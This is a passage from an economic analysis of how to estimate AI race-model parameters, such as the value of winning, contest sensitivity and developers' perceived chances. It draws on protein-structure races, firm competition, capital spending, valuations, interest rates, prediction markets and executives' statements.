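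Quality also fell with potential among the structural genomics groups, but less steeply, and these groups spent longer on high-potential proteins. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition. They estimate that competition makes ordinary scientists finish a high-potential protein over four months (about 20%) sooner than a low-potential one, and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural genomics groups may also have cared somewhat about priority.

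Dividing one effect by the other suggests that each month saved lowers quality by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Estimating an AI race model requires a similar ratio between speed gained and safety given up. This estimate is rough because the archive records time only from the x-ray experiment onward, and scientists can also hurry while growing the crystals. If they do, they save more time per unit of quality lost than the estimate implies.

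The published version adds an experiment in which Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. This makes it harder to attribute the results to some unobserved feature of important proteins. The working paper reports an earlier survey of 7,882 researchers, in which structural biologists saw about as much competition and corner-cutting in their field as other life scientists saw in theirs.

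Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the important proteins again. That took 3.1 years on average and usually required a completely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A rushed protein structure is therefore expensive but repairable, whereas in the Armstrong model the winner's mistake can be a disaster for everyone.

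According to Hill and Stein, structural biologists once avoided rushing by announcing when they had grown crystals of a protein, after which other teams usually left that protein alone. Their model suggests that this was a sensible point to stop a race, since success is uncertain while teams are trying to grow crystals but fairly predictable afterward. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

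### Estimating a race between firms

Economists model an industry with two or ten firms as a dynamic game, because it has too few firms for them to compare hundreds of winners with hundreds of losers. In a dynamic game, firms make choices repeatedly, and each choice affects their future position. Economists look for payoffs that would explain those choices. Bajari, Benkard and Levin set out a widely used method in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (2007). Two imaginary chipmakers, one of which leads at any time, can illustrate it.

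1. Record the state of the industry and each firm's action. In this case, the analyst notes which firm leads in each quarter, and whether each firm invests heavily or lightly.

2. Estimate the firms' choice rules. Suppose the leader invests heavily in three quarters out of four, and the trailing firm in one out of two. The analyst also estimates how often the lead changes hands after each combination of choices.

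3. Simulate the future under these rules, and again with one firm behaving differently. Suppose that over 40 quarters, a firm following the observed rule leads for 20 and invests heavily in 25. If it never invested heavily while behind, it would lead for 12 and invest heavily in 9. If it always invested heavily, it would lead for 25 and invest heavily in 40.

4. Find the payoffs that make the observed rule the best choice. Suppose heavy investment costs an extra $100 million a quarter, and let z be the value of a quarter in the lead, in millions of dollars. Ignoring discounting, following the rule beats never investing from behind if 20z − 2,500 ≥ 12z − 900, so z is at least 200. It beats always investing if 20z − 2,500 ≥ 25z − 4,000, so z is at most 300.

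The firms' behavior therefore implies that a quarter in the lead is worth between $200 million and $300 million. Comparing the rule with more alternatives could narrow the range. An analyst who didn't know the cost of investment would learn only that a quarter in the lead is worth two to three times the cost of heavy investment for one quarter.

The method is convenient because the analyst estimates the rival's behavior directly from the data and never has to solve the game. But the analyst needs to observe firms in each state often enough to estimate what they do there, and has to assume that firms have correct beliefs and play a single equilibrium, both of which are doubtful for AI.

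Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, used a more demanding method to study the race between Intel and AMD, the two main makers of personal computer processors. They chose trial values for buyers' preferences and for how efficiently each firm turns research spending into better chips, then solved and simulated the game. They adjusted the values until the simulated prices, market shares and rates of improvement resembled the real ones. Their data covered 48 quarters, from 1993 to 2004, and included prices, production costs, research spending and chip speed tests.

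With AMD removed from the model, Intel's chips improved 4.2% faster, but prices rose by 50% and buyers were worse off by $12 billion a year. Processors don't wear out, so Intel was still competing with the chips it had already sold. It had to make better ones to persuade people to upgrade, and higher prices made each upgrade more profitable.

The finding that a monopoly would have innovated faster than the two firms did is a reason not to assume that more rivals always means more speed, but it depends on market conditions and modeling choices. If people had been buying their first computers at a high enough rate, the monopoly would have innovated more slowly than the two firms. The result also reverses if the model ignores the durability of chips. It also depends on how easily a trailing firm can learn from the leader. The monopoly improves its chips faster when there is no such learning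 or a great deal of it, while the two competing firms are faster when there is a moderate amount. Even with 12 years of good data, estimating the effect of competition correctly depended on modeling the structure of the market correctly.

Mitsuru Igami, an economist at Yale, used data on hard disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to study why established firms were slower to innovate than new entrants. Established firms had lower costs and a strong reason to get ahead of the newcomers, but innovation would take sales from their existing products. In a working paper, Igami estimated that this loss of sales explained at least 51% of the gap in timing between established firms and entrants. The value of winning a race can therefore differ greatly between competitors, depending on what they already sell.

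*Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) found little evidence of racing when it examined individual research programs inside major drug companies. If the companies were racing, their investments should have responded to each other, but the connection was weak after accounting for events that affected all the companies, such as scientific advances that made a type of drug more promising. Companies also tended to have more success when their rivals did, which suggests that they were learning from each other's research.

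Analysts of AI face the same problem. When several developers increase their spending at the same time, they may be racing, or each may have concluded that investing more would pay off even without rivals. In the second case, an analyst who estimated contest sensitivity (κ) or the value of winning from the joint increase would mistake an ordinary response to better technology for fear of losing.

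### Payoffs in conflicts between states

Governments in an AI race may care about much more than profits. Political scientists have tried to infer governments' preferences from international crises. *Revealing Preferences* (Lewis and Schultz, 2003) uses a game in which one state decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the other state gives in or resists. If the other state resists, the first fights or backs down.

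The analyst works backward from the last choice. Suppose states that meet resistance fight 73% of the time. In a simple logit model, the value of fighting over backing down is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), or about one unit. The unit reflects how much states' payoffs vary for reasons the analyst can't see. The analyst can then treat the other state's choice the same way. If that state often resists despite a 73% chance of war, it must lose a lot by giving in, and this loss is the closest thing in the game to enmity.

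In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) applied a model of repeated disputes to real data to estimate what leaders lose by backing down after making a threat. They found that these losses tend to be greater in democracies. The losses measure resolve, which is related to hostility but distinct from it. A leader who doesn't much mind what the rival would gain may still refuse to back down because voters would punish weakness.

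The same political scientists later tested this kind of estimation in *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* (2021), using artificial crises generated from payoffs they had chosen. Standard methods often failed to recover those payoffs, even with very large samples, because the crisis game can have several equilibria. The researchers' improved methods did better, but anyone estimating enmity from governments' behavior in an AI race would face the same difficulty with far fewer cases.

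### Why AI is harder

The protein studies depend on data from many races. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the citation penalty runs from about 12% to 30%. With only about 16 races, a hundredth as many, the margin of error would be ten times as wide, nearly 90 percentage points in either direction. AI developers compete repeatedly to release better models, but winning one of those contests may be worth very little compared with winning the whole race.

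Quality is also much easier to observe in these fields than in AI. Anyone can look up how well a protein structure fits the data, and speed tests show how good a processor is. Capability tests don't measure an AI developer's safety level, and a developer that took a large risk and was lucky may look the same as one that was careful.

Researchers can also study the losers in some races outside AI. The Protein Data Bank eventually makes structures public even if the scientists who deposited them give up on publishing, and Hill and Stein point to a study by Thompson and Kuhn that identified the losers of patent races among applications rejected for lack of novelty. An AI developer that drops a project after a rival's release usually has no obligation to tell anyone, so the public record contains mainly the projects that went ahead. An analyst who relied on that record could underestimate how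 much developers lose when a rival beats them.

The hardest problem is that none of these races involved an unprecedented catastrophe. In the chipmaker example, the analyst could take the cost of heavy investment from company accounts. Suppose the firms also believed that each quarter of heavy investment carried an expected loss of $100 million from a possible disaster. They would then see the cost as $200 million rather than $100 million, and the same behavior would imply that a quarter in the lead was worth between $400 million and $600 million.

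## The value of winning, inferred from spending, valuations and pay

An analyst can roughly estimate what a developer thinks winning is worth from its spending on AI, if the analyst knows how much an extra dollar improves the developer's chances. Company valuations reflect both the prize (Π) and the base stake (B), but spending reflects only the prize, because a competitor gets the base stake whether or not it wins.

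### Capital spending

Suppose n equal competitors each spend x, and their chances follow the ratio form of the contest success function, in which the exponent m measures how strongly spending counts. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them spends 1% more, its odds against each rival improve by m%, which raises its chance of winning by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points. In equilibrium, that extra chance of the prize is worth exactly what it costs:

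x = m(n − 1)Π/n², so Π = xn²/(m(n − 1))

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. The total for 2026 is $720 billion to $740 billion, or an average of $182.5 billion per company at the midpoint. With n = 4 and m = 1, the prize is $182.5 billion × 16/3, or about $970 billion. If spending counts only half as strongly (m = 0.5), the prize is about $1.9 trillion. If m = 1 but only a third of the spending is an attempt to beat rivals, the prize is about $320 billion.

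Nobody has measured m for AI. In this model, with four firms, it can't be above 4/3, because at that value their combined spending equals the value of the prize, and above it each firm would do better to stay out. The prize must therefore be worth at least as much as the firms together spend on racing.

The estimate depends only weakly on the number of competitors. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, plans to invest $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing Financial Times figures. Adding SpaceX as a fifth competitor raises the estimate from $970 billion to about $1.02 trillion.

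The length of the race matters much more, because comparing one year's spending with the whole prize makes sense only if the whole race takes place in that year. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the same four firms and Oracle at $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, including their estimate of $1.09 trillion for 2027. With n = 5 and m = 1, that implies a prize of about $3.1 trillion.

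The firms may also value winning differently. If m = 1 and total spending is X, a firm that spends x has a prize of X²/(X − x). Amazon's planned $220 billion then implies a prize of $1.04 trillion, and Meta's roughly $140 billion implies $0.90 trillion. This difference doesn't show that Amazon values winning more, because Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on the computing capacity it has committed to OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of Amazon's spending is therefore the effort of two developers that the calculation leaves out.

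### How much of the spending is racing

Wachter and Wachter explain the same spending without assuming that the firms care about beating each other. In their model, a firm whose equipment becomes g times as productive wants g times as much of it. The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. Expanding that stock by a factor of g and then maintaining it for three more years costs $620 billion × (1.75g − 0.75). Setting this equal to the $2.45 trillion of spending gives g = 2.7. The spending therefore makes sense if the firms think AI has made this part of their business 2.7 times as productive.

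The estimate reflects what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* identifies the paper's central assumption as being that expectations are accurate. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that firms may be investing as if each will win a larger share of the market than they can all have at once, as economists expect in a winner-take-all race.

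With an independent estimate of the productivity gain, an analyst could divide the spending between these explanations. The table below applies the contest formula, with n = 5 and m = 1, to the spending that the gain doesn't explain.

| Productivity multiple that firms believe in | Spending it explains, 2024–2027 | Spending left over for racing | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | $0.62 trillion | $1.83 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
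| 1.5 | $1.16 trillion | $1.29 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 2 | $1.71 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2.7 | $2.45 trillion | None | None |

Demand for what the firms are building is strong. Finance.ua reports that Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes strong cloud growth at those two companies as well. This evidence favors the lower rows of the table, but not decisively, because some cloud customers are AI developers that are themselves racing.

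The contest formula also treats spending as lost whether a firm wins or loses, but a losing firm would still own its data centers. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, a firm that gave up after one year could recover three quarters of what it had spent. That would cut the estimate for the four firms from $970 billion to about $240 billion. Chips would probably sell for less if several losing firms tried to sell them at once.

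Cheap capital has a similar effect. If managers think investors are overpaying for their company's shares by 25%, each dollar they raise by selling shares costs the existing owners only 80 cents. The cost of outside funding matters more than it used to, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

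Some of the spending may be defensive. Google's management admits that AI answers and its chatbot Gemini don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. If people are going to switch from search to chatbots anyway, Google may spend heavily to keep the customers it has. Spending can show how much more a company would be worth after winning than after losing, but not what it would be worth in either case. A company that would be worth $1.97 trillion after winning and $1 trillion after losing has an enmity of 0.49 on the Armstrong model's scale. One that would be worth $1.07 trillion after winning and $100 billion after losing has an enmity of 0.91. Both would spend the same amount, but the Armstrong model predicts that the second would take larger risks.

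All of these estimates also leave out the risk of a catastrophe, which would prevent any developer from collecting the prize. If the four firms believe the chance of avoiding one is 80%, regardless of how much they spend, their spending implies a prize of $1.2 trillion instead of $970 billion.

### Executives on spending too little

Some executives have compared the risks of spending too little and spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly.

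Statements like these are about the ratio of two losses. Suppose each unit of capacity that a company lacks costs it u, and each unit it doesn't need costs it o. The best plan is to build enough to meet demand with probability u/(u + o), which is the standard newsvendor formula from operations research. A company that thinks each missing unit costs four times as much as each surplus unit should therefore build enough to have, in its own estimate, an 80% chance of meeting demand.

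A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the prize is large. Pichai added that Alphabet could use any surplus infrastructure elsewhere, which suggests that o is small. Zuckerberg was worried about missing what he expected to be the most important new technology, which suggests that u is large. Only Zuckerberg's argument provides much evidence about the value of winning. Neither executive put a number on the ratio, and both had large budgets to defend.

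### Company valuations

Investors should value each competitor at its chance of winning times the prize, plus its base stake:

V = pΠ + B

The n competitors' chances of winning add up to 1, so if B is the same for all of them, their valuations add up to Π + nB. The gap between two companies' valuations is then Π times the difference in their chances of winning.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest developers to apply this to, because AI is nearly their whole business. Both raised money in February 2026, Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion and OpenAI at about $840 billion, counting the new money. The gap is about $460 billion. Each row of the table below fits both valuations exactly, and the last column assumes four competitors with equal base stakes.

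| OpenAI's chance of winning | Anthropic's chance of winning | Prize Π | Base stake B | Prize share π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | $1.84 trillion | $288 billion | 61% |
| 30% | 10% | $2.30 trillion | $150 billion | 79% |
| 40% | 15% | $1.84 trillion | $104 billion | 82% |
| 60% | 20% | $1.15 trillion | $150 billion | 66% |

An analyst therefore needs to know each company's chance of winning to infer the value of the prize from valuations. If B is equal for both companies and can't be negative, the valuations still imply that investors thought OpenAI at least 2.2 times as likely to win as Anthropic. But B may differ, since OpenAI had far more users. If OpenAI's existing business was worth $460 billion more than Anthropic's, the valuations would be consistent with no prize at all. More recent valuations would change the dollar amounts but wouldn't solve this problem.

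The size of the prize also depends on when the race ends. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI investors require a real return of 15% a year. At that rate, a dollar received in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so if the race ends in ten years, the prize would then be about four times as large as in the table.

Adding up valuations across the industry is harder, because several competitors belong to companies with large businesses outside AI. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its October 2026 results, a loss Finance.ua puts at half a trillion dollars. Alphabet must therefore have been worth nearly $4 trillion before the fall, but we can't tell from the share price how much of that came from Google's chance of winning and how much from search advertising.

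Valuations also reflect investors' beliefs, which can differ a lot from the developers' beliefs used in race models. Investors sold Alphabet shares partly because its managers had committed to spending about $200 billion in 2026, though slower growth in search also worried them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can keep spending even if other shareholders think the prize is small. In a private funding round, a few unusually optimistic buyers may set the price. Investors who own shares in several rivals may hardly care which of them wins.

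### Researchers' pay

In 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers with pay offers that would have been unusual even for chief executives. The New York Times reported that it offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's chief technology officer said that only a few senior roles came with offers that large.

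A company should be willing to pay a researcher up to the value of the prize multiplied by how much the researcher raises its chance of winning. In a race between four equal developers with a contest sensitivity (κ) of 0.075, the value in Gan's model, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points. If the prize is $970 billion, finishing a month earlier is worth about $14 billion, and a day earlier about $450 million. Deitke would have been worth $250 million to Meta if he helped it finish 13 hours earlier.

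The same calculation gives a minimum value for the prize only if the analyst knows how much time Meta expected to save. If Meta expected to save a day, it must have valued winning at $540 billion or more. The minimum falls to $77 billion for a week and $18 billion for a month. All these figures depend on Gan's value for κ, which wasn't estimated from data.

Meta may also have offered this much for reasons that have little to do with the prize. The offer is about $62.5 million a year, less than 0.05% of what Meta plans to spend on capital in 2026. A researcher who helped Meta use its chips even slightly better could earn that back even if Meta didn't win the prize. Hiring from a rival can also slow the rival down. With four equal developers, delaying one rival by a month is worth a third as much as gaining a month. Pay also depends on what other employers are willing to offer, so Meta might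 have paid even more if it had needed to.

### Interest rates and AI releases

Economists have also looked for beliefs about AI in interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is:

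r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the annual probability of extinction. If γ = 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 7% raises the interest rate by five percentage points, and so does a new 5% annual risk of extinction. Interest rates could therefore show that investors expect AI to change the world without showing whether they expect the change to be good.

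Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. They had earlier pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, which suggested either that transformative AI was far off or that markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't appeared in interest rates.

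Uncertainty about growth could partly explain low interest rates, because it makes people save more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year but is very uncertain, and the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. If they are right, low rates are much weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at changes in interest rates instead of their level. It examines yields on US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

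Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this was luck by comparing the result with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Over a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, a result this strong would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.039, after correcting for the number of bonds tested). The evidence was weaker with 30 days on either side (p = 0.132).

They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast when general AI will arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the typical forecast moved earlier, but not around the 13 where it moved later. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts the opposite if faster AI progress means more growth or more risk of extinction.

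In a simple model, the average release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the annual probability of an extreme outcome (such as extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI might enrich shareholders while leaving buyers of government bonds worse off. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes that growth from AI would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which mostly didn't change around the time of the releases.

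The result also depends on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added models that anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models, rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones, and barely changed overall. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

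Even a consistent result would reveal little about the prize, because a government bond pays the same whichever developer wins. Björkegren suggests that open and closed models may change investors' beliefs about who will receive the gains from AI, which would be relevant to the prize share, but his data can't separate this explanation from his others. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that if the people who are wealthiest when AI arrives will control most of its labor, competition to become wealthy can substantially raise interest rates beforehand. High rates may therefore partly reflect competition for shares of the gains.

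Share prices are closer to what is needed for a race model. If there is a large prize, a strong release by one developer should reduce the value of its rivals. Andrews and Farboodi looked only at the S&P 500 and the chipmaker Nvidia, and both mostly moved around releases as they would have around random dates. Neither would necessarily react to a change in which developer was ahead. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to several of them.

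### What money leaves out

Governments may want to win for military reasons, and national security has no market price. Their budgets are also an incomplete measure of how much they value winning, because a government can try to win by restricting a rival's access to chips, which costs it much less than building data centers.

Developers may have aims beyond profit. A founder who wants to decide how people use AI, or who thinks a rival would handle it dangerously, could value winning more than any investor does. Spending reflects those aims if the founder controls the budget, whereas valuations mostly reflect what investors expect to earn. An analyst could in principle subtract the prize implied by valuations from the prize implied by spending to estimate how much developers value their other aims. But estimates of the prize run from zero to about $3 trillion based on spending and from zero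 to more than $2 trillion based on valuations, so the difference is too uncertain to be informative.

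## How likely developers think they are to win

A developer decides how hard to race using its own estimate of its chance of winning. That estimate can be far from the odds that investors, forecasters and journalists give, and from the true chance, which nobody knows during the race. Suppose a developer's true chance is 10%, forecasters put it at 20%, and its chief executive believes it is 40%. The forecasters' number is the easiest to find, but it is useful only as an estimate of one of the other two.

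Whether a developer puts its chance of winning at 10% or 40% has a large effect on its behavior. In the logit contest that Gan uses, finishing a month earlier raises a developer's chance of winning by about κp(1 − p), where p is its current chance. With κ at 0.075, a month is worth about 1.9 percentage points to a developer that gives itself a 50% chance, and about 0.7 points to one that gives itself 10% or 90%. A developer that believes its chance is 40% when it is really 10% will therefore give up 2.7 times as much as it should to finish a month earlier. Overconfidence can also make a developer give up too little. If it believes its chance is 90% when it is really 50%, it will give up only about a third as much as it should.

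Hill and Stein found that structural biologists greatly overestimate the chance that a rival will publish first, so developers could be underconfident as well as overconfident. An analyst could detect overconfidence long before anyone wins, because the developers' true chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If three developers each privately believe they have a 50% chance, at least one of them is overconfident.

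### What counts as winning

"Winning" might mean topping a benchmark (a standard test of AI models), having the largest share of the market, or being first to build an AI so capable that rivals can't catch up. In race models, it usually means the last of these, because that ends the race and decides who gets the prize. Most of the evidence, however, is about benchmarks and markets.

These definitions can give different leaders at the same time. Axios described OpenAI as seemingly unstoppable through the fall of 2025, then Google as the company to beat, and Anthropic as dominating the story by the spring of 2026. But OpenAI's models ranked first throughout that spring on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The market leader also depends on the measure. On Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests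 to various AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

### What outsiders think

Kalshi, a US prediction market, lets people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Traders can bet on which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026, judged by which one tops LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between anonymous answers. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that on August 14, traders gave Anthropic's Claude a 66.2% chance, OpenAI's ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%.

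Kalshi also offers contracts on which company will lead the coding section of LiveBench, a set of regularly updated tests. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in late August traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while a panel of eight experts gave it a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to a win by a company without a contract, in which case every contract would pay nothing. Informed outsiders therefore differed by about 25 percentage points on Anthropic's chances, even though the question was narrow and a public leaderboard would settle it in four months.

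Seven of the eight panelists thought the biggest source of uncertainty was whether OpenAI would release a version of GPT-5.6 specialized for coding. OpenAI knew much more about its plans than the traders did. Developers also hold back stronger models for internal use, as FutureSearch notes in a forecast of whether OpenAI's next model could stay on top for four weeks. A developer's own estimate could therefore be very different from the market price even if both the developer and the traders reason well. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading only makes prediction markets more accurate. If so, employees who bet on their employer's unreleased models would bring the price closer to what the developer believes.

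A race model needs the probability that a developer will reach a decisive capability first, and even an accurate market price for topping LM Arena on December 31 would not measure that. The best-known long-range forecasts, such as those on Metaculus, are about when general AI will arrive, not who will build it. A market on who builds it would also be hard to interpret, since traders would have little reason to bet on outcomes in which AI has killed them or made money much less useful. Company valuations reflect expectations over a longer period, but they are consistent with many different chances of winning.

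### What frequent lead changes reveal

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. For example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, although the margin of error on each score was several points.

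Epoch's list counts changes of leading model, which happen more often than changes of leading company. Three of the five longest leads since GPT-4 ended when OpenAI overtook its own model. Grouped by company, the list shows only about eight changes, or one every three to four months, and OpenAI led for at least about two thirds of the period. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is therefore partly right to read the list as a sign of much fiercer competition.

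The record could still mean that a short head start barely improves a developer's chance of winning. If three equally strong companies took the lead from each other at random, with eight changes in 27 months, the company in front today would have a 38% chance of being in front six months from now, only slightly better than one in three. An analyst might conclude from this pattern that κ is low. At Gan's κ of 0.075, a seven-week head start raises a developer's chance of winning an even two-way race from 50% to only 53%.

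This inference has two problems. First, OpenAI returned to the top too often for the companies to have been equally strong, so some of them probably have a lasting advantage that doesn't show on a leaderboard when a rival has the newest model. Second, companies release models at different times. If three developers improve at the same rate and take turns releasing models, each will lead for a few weeks although none is really ahead. Frequent lead changes are then evidence that the lead, Δ, is small, but they can't be used to estimate κ. The lead in a bicycle race may change dozens of times, and whoever is ahead at the finish still wins the whole prize.

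Revenue is better evidence about the value of a temporary lead. TechCentral.ie reports that in the most recent quarter, Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old. Its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes that period as a rough patch in the relative quality of Anthropic's models. These figures suggest that a better model attracts customers but does little to keep them once it loses its lead. They don't establish this, because customers who upgrade from one Claude model to the next also raise the share of revenue that comes from new models.

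A head start could matter far more near the end of the race. If a developer's capability doubles every four months, a one-month lead makes it 19% more capable than its rival. If AI takes over much of the research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it twice as capable. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this kind of self-improvement. UA.News reports in *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic added in an amended version that it may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though none of its current models has done so. A developer could therefore reasonably believe that κ has been low so far and will be high near the end of the race.

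Between countries, the lead has been much more stable. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. With κ at 0.075, a seven-month lead at the finish would give the United States a 63% chance of winning a two-way race. A government and a company looking at the same index could therefore have very different views of how secure a leader's position is.

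### What entry and exit reveal

A developer that cares only about money should enter a race if its chance of the prize plus its base stake is worth more than the cost, or pΠ + B > C. Its entry therefore implies that:

p > (C − B)/Π

This bound is usually weak. If the prize is $970 billion and the base stake is zero, a developer that spends $20 billion needs only a 2% chance of winning to break even. If its ordinary business would cover the $20 billion anyway, it would break even with no chance of winning.

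Founders may also enter for reasons other than money. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI later that year. Somebody who strongly dislikes the prospect of Google winning could sensibly start a competitor even if its chance of success were very small.

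If a developer leaves a race because it expects to lose, its exit gives an upper bound on p. Musk's company xAI shows how difficult it is to tell whether this has happened. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought xAI in February 2026, and more than 50 employees then left for competitors, according to TIME (2026). Downloads of Grok had fallen by 60% since January, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told the magazine that xAI was falling behind. Employees know more than outsiders about their company's prospects, so their departure might mean that they expected xAI to lose. But researchers also move for other reasons, such as the pay Meta offered in 2025, and SpaceX's plan to invest $88 billion in 2026 suggests that it is not leaving the race.

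### When a statement reveals a belief

The alternative is to use what developers say about their chances. A statement is good evidence of a belief if the speaker is well informed, means something definite by "winning", and has more to lose than to gain by misleading the audience. Suppose a company gains G by exaggerating its chances, but loses L if the exaggeration is proved, which happens with probability q. The company can then expect to do better by being honest when qL > G. For example, if exaggerating saves a company $1 billion on its next funding round and a successful lawsuit would cost it $20 billion, exaggerating is profitable on average unless the chance of losing that lawsuit is above 5%.

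Executives who lie about last month's revenue are likely to be found out, but a lie in a forecast is unlikely to be proven because they can always say they believed the forecast. The main exception is when a court makes public internal messages that contradict them.

By this standard, internal messages and sworn testimony are the best sources. Executives who mislead their colleagues risk making bad decisions together, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. A private diary is better still, since its writer has no audience to impress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in his diary in 2017 that switching to a for-profit company within months would mean "we were lying all along", according to IBTimes UK's *Smoking Gun Memo Rocks OpenAI Trial as Elon Musk Faces 'Painful' Grilling*.

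Securities filings come next, because investors can sue over false statements in them. Investors can also sue over omitted risks, so filings lean toward pessimism. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page prospectus is about risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic warns that rival models may become harder to tell apart and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, but given this tendency to list many risks, the warnings are only weak evidence that it expects to lose ground.

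Companies' reports on the risks of their models rank lower. Regulators and outside researchers read these reports closely, but the companies choose most of what goes in them. Executives can be vague in interviews and rarely face consequences for being wrong, so interviews rank below the reports and above only promotional material.

The audience determines which way a developer is likely to shade its claims:

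| Audience | What the developer wants | How it gains by shading its chances |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Cheap funding now and no lawsuits later | Upward in sales pitches, downward in lists of risks |
| Recruits | Researchers who could work for a rival | Upward, because few people want to join the loser |
| Regulators | Light rules and no antitrust case | Downward, because close rivals make competition look healthy and delay look dangerous |
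| Rivals | Less effort from them | Upward to make them give up, downward to stop them from hurrying |

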